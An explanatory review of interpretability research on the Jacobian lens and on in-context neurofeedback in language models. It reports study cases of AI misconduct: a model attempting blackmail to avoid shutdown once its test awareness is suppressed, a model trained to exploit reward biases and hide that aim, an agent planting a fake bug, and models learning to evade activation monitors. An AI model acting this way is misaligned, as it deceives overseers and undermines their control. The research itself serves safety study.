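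The lens also works on some less conventional designs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied it to models that run the same layers repeatedly. One model had to think of a sport without naming it, and wrote about a boot hitting "a sphere". At a middle layer, the lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already weakly detected the right word, so the correction made less difference. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) adapted the method to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

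The Jacobian lens has performed less well on older, smaller models. In an informal test on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked correct answers higher than the Jacobian lens did at every layer, even when the Jacobian was averaged over 150 texts.

*Pranav Viswanath’s Shortform* also offers some support for the finding that most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space. Viswanath split concept vectors for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into J-space and non-J-space parts, and found that the non-J-space part held most of the variance. However, the model reported only the J-space part when either was added to its activations.

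### What the lens misses

The most obvious limit of the lens is that it has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and the researcher has to guess the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to it, and computed the direction that best separates those activations from the ones for other words. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the original lens did much worse on longer words. But the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

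A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The words "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether the J-space records who fills which role. The researchers first reproduced basic lens results on three open models, then trained probes to recover the roles. On Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 3 12B, probes on the J-space did no better than probes on a random subspace, and usually did worse. Even with the most favourable setting, accuracy was 0.645 for the J-space, compared with at least 0.678 for the random subspace. If the models represent roles, they do not seem to do so preferentially in the J-space.

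Some word lists make no sense, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name or something meaningful they don't recognise. They are also unsure about the first third of the network. Early layers may contain nothing the model could output as words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation over so many layers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight models, includes a variant called the R-lens, which modifies the backward calculation to reduce errors that could build up from layer to layer.

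### Why the 10% applies only to this lens

The share of variance along the token directions depends on which directions remain after averaging, and averaging can remove some that matter. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example with two directions that affect the output equally strongly. The first always has the same effect, but the sign of the second's effect varies from one text to another and alternates from one later token to the next. The second effect averages to zero, so every token direction points along the first.

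The token directions therefore capture only the variance along the first direction, which could be 1% or 99% of the total without changing the lens. The way the lens works doesn't guarantee a small share, so researchers have to measure the share for each model. The example also shows that an effect can be strong in every text and still not show up in the lens.

A different average would give different directions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest Jacobians occur mostly between certain pairs of positions, such as a token and itself. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes averaging only over the pairs with the largest Jacobians.

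Allowing whole phrases would also change the estimate. Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens" for Claude Haiku 4.5. The lens describes an activation with a short list of phrases and rebuilds it from their directions. It explained 31% of the variance on average, but the team had first rescaled the activations to reduce differences in variance between directions, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 10%. It still suggests that single tokens miss a good deal of what the model could put into words. Early in the middle band, the MLPs also amplify some autoencoder features even more than they amplify the token directions, so those features may be closer to what the network uses.

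The other 90% of the activity can also affect what the model does. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether Llama 3.1 8B accepts a value shown to it in an arithmetic problem. The researchers swapped the J-space component and the remainder separately between runs in which the model accepted the value and runs in which it did not. The entire effect came from swapping the remainder. At the same position, the lens gave words such as "but" and "instead", which fit a comment on the problem but did not affect the decision. When the researchers split the activations using sparse autoencoder features instead, both parts had some effect.

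The 10% could also overestimate the share of activity that the model can access for reasoning or report. Some lens words in the middle layers are predictions of the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues have no principled way to separate these from intermediate thoughts.

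## Which computations depend on the word-linked directions

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in a model's activations, but behaviour could depend on it much more than that share suggests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by changing the J-space part of an activation and the remainder separately and comparing the effects. The model seems to need the J-space to name a concept or to use that concept in an unspoken step of reasoning, but it can continue a text, classify it or find an answer in it largely without the J-space.

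### Naming a concept

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport or an animal, and then to name it in one word. While the model ran, they swapped the item it had chosen for a random one from the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. When they made the swap with the lens directions for the two words, the new item rose into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

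The lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output, so this result is not very surprising. A better test is whether the rest of a concept's representation has the same effect. The researchers split each of a set of concept vectors, computed without the lens, into its J-space part and the remainder, which holds about 93% of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaling every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new answer in the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

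Even that 5% seems to depend on the J-space. A later layer could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back along the token directions. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant amounts along those directions at their original values in every layer, swapping the remainders had no effect.

Equal-sized changes measure the effect per unit of length, but in the concept vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. This extra length probably doesn't make up for the remainder's weaker effect. When the team planted concepts in the model and asked it to report them, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

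### Unspoken steps of reasoning

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's word lists at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

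This result is harder to attribute to the way the lens selects directions. The lens selects the direction for "ant" because it makes the model more likely, on average, to output "ant", but here that direction made the model output "6". Later layers probably retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal was represented in the J-space.

Across the team's two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "ant" happened to overlap with the one for "6", so that the swap changed the answer directly, swapping the animals should work at the same depth as swapping the numbers.

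The J-space can also hold a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model wrote the word. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

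On 50 two-step questions, swapping the lens directions of the intermediate concepts produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, the team used 90 two-step questions and computed a difference-of-means probe for each unspoken concept. For each probe, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each probe as before and repeated the swap.

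| Swapped between two concepts | Naming: new answer in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space parts of the concepts' vectors or probes | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with the J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder matters more for reasoning than for naming, but most of its effect disappears when it can't change the J-space. This suggests that the model stores much of the concept outside the J-space and passes it through the J-space to use it. The remainder alone may be able to do more than the 6% indicates, because holding the J-space at its original values keeps the old concept there, where it competes with the new concept in the remainder.

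If the J-space is a shared format, the same swap should work for any task that uses the concept. When the team swapped "France" for "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps put the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers.

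The swaps worked best for concepts that were already strongly present along their lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model computes with numbers outside the J-space or uses directions that the lens fails to match. But at least some arithmetic appears in the lens. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 followed at about 79%, and 49 came in the final layers.

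Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of these tests on Qwen3.6-27B and reported the results in Anthropic's collection of invited reviews, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The tests on translation and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says the failures could be due to the team's own errors or to Qwen being a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

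Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", changing the country also changes the capital without a separate second step. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude, because the intermediate swap worked earlier than the answer swap in Claude. But the evidence for reasoning through the J-space is weaker in other models, especially since the study of Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic found the whole effect in the remainder.

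### Automatic and flexible uses of the same information

A model can use the same information with or without the J-space, depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or check whether the passage switched languages. In each case, they replaced the language's lens direction with another language's at the question's tokens.

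Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model identify a Spanish passage as French. The model also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a word's presence in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it.

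The swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still attend to its Spanish words, which may be all it needs to continue in Spanish. The same words were available when the model had to name the language, but it gave the swapped-in one.

In a second experiment, the automatic task was to continue a text with lines of fixed width, which requires the model to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. The model broke lines in the right place although no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break.

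When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They also asked for the first letter of the count, which didn't require the model to output a number. Numbers still appeared, at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern was similar across 11 passages. The model can therefore bring the count into the J-space when a question depends on it, but the researchers don't know how it does this.

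The same lens direction can also have different roles at different depths. The team used 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or one that the sentence did not describe. Ablating the direction for "France" in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" on both tasks. Ablating it in the earlier middle layers barely affected the first task, but on the second the model gave the implied concept by mistake about five times as often. Disturbing a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

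Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic" and suggest that the word could be defined that way. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition and predict nothing. The researchers chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear beforehand, and say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

### Fourteen tasks without the strongest J-space contents

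In a broader test, the researchers ablated the ten most active lens directions in the J-space at each token, over a range of layers, without choosing a concept in advance. They did not ablate directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed most predictions on ordinary text much less. Where it did change a prediction, the model often continued fluently but lost information inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Results differed sharply across the fourteen tasks.

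| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | MMLU multiple-choice questions; picking the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD); classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Fell well below the unablated Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions; trivia without answer options (TriviaQA); completing analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher; summarising; translating; writing sonnets |
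| Much less harm with written steps than without | School maths problems (GSM8K), solved with written reasoning or answered directly, which count as two tasks |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse and classify text, but can no longer infer something abstract from the context and generate text that depends on it. The maths results fit this well, because a model that writes out its intermediate results can read them back from the text and doesn't need to hold them in the J-space.

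The list also suggests a simpler explanation. In the tasks that survived, the answer is already in the prompt or is one of a few fixed labels, while most of the tasks that failed require the model to produce new words. For instance, MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only MMLU provides the possible answers. MMLU also detects damage poorly, since its scores barely moved in the persona-vector experiments even when steering had made the model incoherent. The maths results count somewhat against this explanation, because a written solution also contains much new text. The two kinds of difficulty overlap too much in these fourteen tasks to separate fully.

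### Test awareness in a safety audit

The most practical use of these interventions so far is in a safety test where a model might resort to blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant with access to a company's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, a sign that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

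Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens that clearly referred to the scenario being artificial, such as "simulation" and "benchmark". Each had ranked among the top 20 lens words somewhere in the six versions of the test. They then ablated these tokens' directions throughout the middle layers and ran each version 30 times with and without the ablation.

The share of runs in which the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or about 7%. A safety tester who saw only the original runs would have concluded that the model never attempts blackmail in this scenario. In the great majority of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour depended partly, but not entirely, on recognising the test.

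Nanda suggests that ablating the direction for "fictional" may simply make the model less likely to write the word, and that the model may behave differently when it hasn't written that it is in a test. The unaltered runs offer a partial check. In about 52 of them, the model did not mention a test, and none led to blackmail. If omitting the remark were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, we would expect about four attempts in those runs. Nanda also expects the ablation to have some real effect. But the runs in which the model did not mention a test may differ in other ways, and the published comparison doesn't include the removal of 28 unrelated directions.

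In other audits, the team only read the lens. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, the model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attack. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation from the transcript alone, and expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting such hypotheses, which researchers then have to check with other methods.

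The team also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes to get a higher score. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the user asked for a simple multiplication, but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

Training can also target the J-space. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the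 score back to 0.22, while the same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25. In a second test, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but ablation only raised it to 0.23, so part of the improvement did not depend on the ablated directions.

### Why monitoring the J-space is not sufficient

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as a way to flag transcripts for review using little compute, but they do not claim that every dangerous plan would show up in it. In the line-break experiment, the model used a character count that the lens never showed, and a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and be missed in the same way. A plan may also depend on a concept with no single-token name, which the lens handles poorly.

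Even when the lens picks up a relevant concept, it can be hard to build a reliable monitor from the reading. The team scored test awareness in Opus 4.6 from the lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation". The scores had an AUROC of 0.853 against labels from a natural-language autoencoder, a method that trains one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. But the autoencoder method had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions, and with real cases that rare, a monitor of this quality would probably raise mostly false alarms. The labels may also be wrong.

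In another experiment, an AI auditor used lens readings to assess 18 claims about what a model was representing in six transcripts. This auditor did about as well as one using natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts and worse on the other two. In one of those two, the model had answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker from the start, but the lens readings showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka".

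### Objections to the workspace interpretation

Global workspace theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A workspace of limited capacity selects some of their information and broadcasts it to all of them. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, information enters the workspace through a sudden, all-or-nothing "ignition", and loops between brain regions then keep it there.

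Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the J-space findings a landmark in consciousness research because they offer a testable, mechanistic version of global workspace theory. They also list several differences from the brain. They wrote their commentary while Gurnee and colleagues were still working on the paper, and some of the objections in the commentary led to new experiments.

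One objection was that the draft did not demonstrate ignition. Gurnee and colleagues responded with the test that mixes two country names. In that test, activations in the middle layers switch abruptly from one country to the other. When the mixture was even, the J-space part of the activation had settled on one country in most trials by about halfway through the network, while much of the rest of the activation was still between the two. This resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider the question open. They propose showing a model images at different contrasts to see whether J-space contents switch on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly.

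They also doubted that a space with about 25 active concepts was limited enough, since human working memory holds only three or four items. The experiments with word lists reduced the estimate to about six unrelated words. The team also tested for competition by having the model copy a sentence while thinking about two things at once. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared in the lens at the same token about as often as expected by chance. But with a concept and a sum, when one was in the lens at a token, the other was there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The correct result of the sum appeared somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task. So there is some competition for the J-space, but it depends on the task and is milder than the bottleneck the theory describes in people.

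The lack of loops is a more basic difference, because information in a transformer passes through the layers only once per token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as there are layers, and that the model can continue longer by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this may reduce the difference, but it does not remove it, because everything the model carries forward by writing must pass through one token at a time.

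In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on the moral status of AI systems, raise what is probably the strongest objection. They distinguish three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream serves as a workspace for specialised modules, as the theory requires.

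The experiments don't establish the second claim because one tool can find representations that have little else in common. The model might use one mechanism to make intermediate results available for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The lens would pick up both because it selects any direction that affects future output. Butlin and colleagues add that the strong influence of these directions inside the network may reflect how the lens selects them, so that influence is weak evidence of a shared broadcasting system.

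Gurnee and colleagues concede much of this. They say they have no evidence of separate modules and no account of how information enters the J-space. They claim a similarity in function rather than architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Nanda is convinced by the evidence for a working memory but has no strong opinion on whether it amounts to a global workspace.

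The best evidence for a single stream is the small group of attention heads that relay token directions between positions. Butlin and colleagues find this evidence inconclusive because the published scores are averages, which would be about the same if each head relayed only a fragment of the J-space. They would be more convinced by heads that accurately relay most of the J-space's contents.

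## Teaching a model in context to report and shift its own activations

Ji-An and colleagues asked whether a model can report where its activations fall along a direction, or shift them along it. Unlike in swaps and ablations, the researchers don't change the activations directly. They only give the model a prompt containing sentences with labels computed from the model's own activations. The model has to work out from these examples what the labels measure. The method comes from neurofeedback, a technique for teaching people and animals to control their own brain activity.

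### Neurofeedback in people and animals

In neurofeedback, researchers measure a person's brain activity, turn it into a single score and show the person the score in real time. In an experiment on reducing fear, for example, participants look at pictures of spiders and see a fear score computed from their brain activity. They try to lower the score with any mental strategy they like, such as imagining a lovely spider.

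In a variant called decoded neurofeedback, participants don't know what the score measures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could change a person's taste in faces. Researchers train a classifier, much like a probe, to predict the person's ratings of faces from brain activity. They then show the person a face and a circle, and ask the person to make the circle as large as possible. The circle grows with the classifier's score, and the person learns by trial and error what makes it grow. Afterwards, they check whether the person now finds neutral faces more attractive.

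Some people learn to shift their own brain activity through neurofeedback better than others. *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback* found that stronger connections within the brain's control network predicted success across five studies.

In experiments with monkeys, Sadtler and colleagues (2014) found that signals within the brain's usual patterns of activity, which they call the intrinsic manifold, are easier to learn to control than signals outside them. For example, if the activity of two neurons usually rises and falls together, a score based on their sum follows a pattern the brain already produces, while a score based on their difference requires one it rarely produces.

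This limit isn't absolute, because people and animals have learned to control single neurons, even independently of their neighbours. But Ji-An and colleagues point out that neurofeedback training typically takes hours or days, which is long enough for the connections between neurons to change. The models in their study have fixed weights and can learn only from the prompt.

### From a sentence to a label

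The main experiments use ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Ji-An and colleagues sampled 1,200 descriptions, used 600 to find directions, and kept the other 600 for the prompts.

To label a sentence, they average the model's activations at one layer over the sentence's tokens. They then take the dot product of this average, h̄, with the chosen direction w, which they call the target axis:

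a = w · h̄

The label is 1 if the reading a is above the median and 0 if it is below, so guessing is right about half the time. Labels with eight levels instead of two gave similar results.

The prompt begins by telling the model that each score reflects "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", and asks it to work out how the score is calculated. A series of exchanges follows. The user's message is always "Say something", which reveals nothing about the target axis. The reply, which the researchers fill in, is a sentence from the dataset and its label. A short prompt with invented sentences might contain the following replies:

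| Sentence | Label from a morality axis | Label from a different axis |
|---|---|---|
| I gave my seat to a man on crutches. | 1 | 0 |
| I read my sister's diary while she was out. | 0 | 0 |
| I returned the extra change to the cashier. | 1 | 1 |
| I blamed a colleague for my own mistake. | 0 | 1 |
| I watered my neighbour's plants as promised. | ? | ? |

A real prompt uses only one of the two columns of labels. The sentences are the same for both columns, so the model can identify the target axis only from the pattern of 0s and 1s. The number of examples ranged from 0 to 256.

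One of the target axes, the morality axis, comes from a logistic regression that Ji-An and colleagues trained at each layer to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. The others are principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Unlike the morality axis, most of the components have no obvious meaning, and the later ones explain very little variance.

The models do three tasks with these prompts. In the reporting task, the model predicts the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, the researchers tell it to imitate label 0 or label 1, and it writes its own sentence. In implicit control, the researchers give the same instruction but supply a randomly chosen sentence as the reply. The model can't affect its activations by choosing its words here, so any effect of the instruction must come from how it processes the sentence.

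A model might also react to the digits themselves, for instance by writing more cheerful sentences when it has to imitate a 1. The researchers therefore swapped the two labels in half the runs.

They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion.

### Reporting a reading

Llama 3.1 8B reported labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. Its accuracy on the morality axis rose quickly, then levelled off, and stayed higher than on the components. It did better on the early components than on the later ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that an axis is easier to report if it has a clear meaning or explains a lot of variance. They got similar results with datasets on true and false statements, happy and sad emotions, and sycophancy.

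Meaning and variance don't fully explain the accuracy, which also varied between layers for a given component. The component's similarity to the morality axis did not account for this variation.

The researchers' "ideal observer", a logistic-regression classifier that reads all the activations directly, was much more accurate than the models. This is unsurprising, since the activations contain everything needed to predict each label, which depends only on whether one dot product is above a threshold.

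Ji-An and colleagues derive their labels from the model's own activations, whereas the labels in ordinary in-context learning come from outside the model. They argue that this is an advantage because the model has to monitor its activations to predict the labels. An earlier version of their paper did not claim to reveal abilities beyond those in ordinary in-context learning. That caution seems justified, at least for the morality axis, because an outsider could guess many of those labels from the sentences alone.

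*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of the reporting task to test whether Gemma and Llama models can report which belief is dominant in their activations. The researchers also changed the activations directly, which changed the models' reports, and they consider this preliminary evidence that the models monitor their beliefs. The result shows that the reports depend on the activations. But a model also processes text through its activations, so the intervention may have changed the reports by changing how the model interpreted the text.

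### Shifting a reading

In the control tasks, Ji-An and colleagues compare the readings when the model imitates label 1 with the readings when it imitates label 0. They measure the difference with Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

d = (ā₁ − ā₀) / s

Here ā₁ and ā₀ are the average readings under the two instructions, and s is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.2 and s is 1, then d is 0.8. For normally distributed readings, a random reading from the label-1 group is then higher than a random reading from the label-0 group about 71% of the time. This happens 50% of the time when d is 0 and about 92% of the time when d is 2.

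A value of d also has a margin of error. With 100 readings in each group, a measured d of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

Dividing by s makes different axes comparable. A late component's readings cover a narrow range, so even a complete separation of the two groups would be a small shift in absolute terms, but d would still be large.

When the models wrote their own sentences, d was highest for the morality axis, lower for the early components (1 to 8) and lowest for the late ones (32 to 512) in both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The effects generally grew with the number of examples.

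Implicit control showed a similar pattern but was much weaker, so much of the effect in explicit control came from the words the model chose. In the early layers, implicit control was close to zero. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that these layers may not be able to process the instruction. The supplied sentence also limits how much early activations can change, because they mostly reflect the current token, and the tokens were the same under both instructions.

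On the morality axis, both kinds of control tended to be stronger in deeper layers and larger models. Llama 3 models showed more control than Qwen 2.5 models of similar size at the same relative depth. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, its readings sometimes went beyond their usual range, although the prompt did not include an instruction to produce extreme values.

To find out where in the network this control arises, the researchers took the morality axis from one layer and measured every other layer's activations along it. The difference between the two instructions grew gradually up to the layer the axis came from, so many layers contribute to the shift. After that layer, the difference sometimes levelled off.

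### Effects on other axes

A prompt that targets one axis also shifts the activations along others. To measure how selective the control is, Ji-An and colleagues divide the effect on the target component by the average effect on all the components they tested, ignoring the signs:

control precision = |d on the target| / average |d|

If a prompt moves its target by 0.6 and the average component by 0.3, the precision is 2. A precision of 1 means the target moved only as much as the average component.

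Precision was usually higher for early components than for late ones, and lower in implicit control than in explicit control. Strangely, though, prompts that targeted an early component usually moved that component less than prompts that targeted other axes did.

This makes it doubtful that the model had identified the early components. A prompt with labels from the morality axis leads the model to write about better or worse conduct, which may shift several components at once. A large d on component 2 is therefore weak evidence that the model can control that component specifically.

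### The claim of a small "metacognitive space"

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the axes a model can report or control span a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activation space, and that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations. They compare this to the finding that animals learn to control signals more easily within the intrinsic manifold than outside it.

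The claim about size goes well beyond the data. The control experiments tested eight axes in each layer. Seven were principal components, none after the 512th. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions in each layer, so this is a tiny sample of the possible directions.

The earlier version of the paper estimates that there are between 32 and 128 controllable dimensions, because average control precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. The range was the same for Llama 3.1 70B.

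But this procedure only finds where precision falls below 1 among seven widely spaced components, and treats a component's number as a count of dimensions. That would be right only if the model could control every component before that point and none after it, and the researchers tested no components between 8 and 32 or between 32 and 128.

Precision is also the wrong quantity for this purpose because it measures selectivity rather than strength. If a prompt moves its target by 0.6 and the average component by 0.8, the precision is 0.75 and the target counts as uncontrollable. If another prompt moves its target by 0.15 and the average component by 0.1, the precision is 1.5 and the target counts as controllable, although it moved a quarter as far as the first. If the prompts had no effect on any component, chance differences would still give each component a small |d|, and the precision would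 vary around 1.

The late components may not be stable directions either. If Ji-An and colleagues computed the components from one average activation per sentence, as they did the labels, their 600 sentences can define at most 599 components. Component 512 would then be near the end of the list, and a different sample of sentences would probably produce quite different components there. A model's failure to control such a direction is weak evidence about its access to its activations.

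A more basic problem is that the reportable axes may have a large span. The model reported the morality axis better than any component. It could presumably also learn to label sentences by whether they mention food, the weather or a relative, and each label would give another logistic-regression axis. With thousands of such concepts, the axes could span all 4,096 dimensions, even if the model could report hardly any mixture of them. The token directions of the Jacobian lens raised the same problem.

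The experiments support the narrower claim that, on these kinds of text and with up to 256 examples, the models reported and controlled a meaningful axis better than principal components, and early principal components better than late ones.

### Lack of access or lack of learning

To report a late component, the model has to infer which direction the labels follow, and its later layers have to be able to read the activations along that direction. A failure could come from either step. The first step is hard even for a learner with perfect access to the activations, because 256 labels are compatible with a huge number of directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

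A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a learner that can read every activation exactly. It estimates the target axis as the difference of means between the examples labelled 1 and those labelled 0. Assume that the activations vary independently along the components, with normal distributions and variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. After N examples, the learner's accuracy on component g is approximately

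1/2 + (1/π) arctan(0.8 λ_g √N / √S)

where S is the sum of the squared variances of all the other components. The accuracy depends on how much the target varies compared with everything else, because chance differences along the other components distort the estimate of the axis.

Suppose that the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 256 examples, the learner would then have these accuracies:

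| Target component | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 8 | 79% |
| 32 | 60% |
| 128 | 52% |
| 512 | 51% |

The learner in this calculation has access to every dimension by assumption, but its results look as if it can access only a few dozen. We would therefore expect limited learning alone to give high-variance axes an advantage. The calculation doesn't show that the models learn this way. The "ideal observer", a classifier with full access, can do much better than the models did, but this gap could come from a weaker way of learning, limited access, or both.

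Telling the model what to change is one way to separate the two explanations, because the model then doesn't have to learn the axis from examples. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* did this with 25 open models of 4 to 744 billion weights. Most could strengthen a concept in their residual stream on command and vary its strength during specific parts of a task. They could not control the layer at which this happened. So for named concepts, learning which direction to use may be a large part of the difficulty. The result doesn't help with unnamed components, because nobody can describe them to the model in words.

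More practice might help with those. Ji-An and colleagues gave each model a single attempt at control, with no feedback on its performance. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, instead had models write a series of sentences and showed them a numerical score after each one. They used 42 scores, including readings along random mixtures of components with ranks from 20 to 3,000.

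By the 20th turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its scores by an average of 24 points in the requested direction, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole normal range. Only six of the 42 scores came from probes for a recognisable concept. Those six would have had to move by an average of 168 points to account for the whole shift, so the model must also have moved some of the other scores. It did this by choosing what to write, which doesn't require access to its activations. Three of the other four models barely moved their scores, so feedback alone is not enough to produce the shift.

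Training the weights is closer to what happens in animals over hours or days of neurofeedback. Baldelli and colleagues cite McGuinness and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to hide harmless concepts from activation monitors and found that it could then evade monitors not used in its training. A model that can't control a direction from examples in its prompt may therefore still learn to do so through training. Aoki and colleagues likewise say that failure on their stricter neurofeedback test would not rule out the ability.

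Ji-An and colleagues suggest using neurofeedback to find directions that a model can hardly control, such as the late principal components, and training safety monitors only on those. This could make a monitor harder to fool with examples in a prompt, provided that the late components contain enough information about the behaviour being monitored. But if the model can't control them only because it hasn't learned to, further training could remove the protection, and developers would have to repeat the test after every update to the model.

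## Testing whether a model needs access to its activations to succeed

A model may be able to succeed in a neurofeedback experiment from the text alone, because an outsider could guess many of the labels from the sentences. Researchers therefore ask whether the model did better than an outsider could have with the same text.

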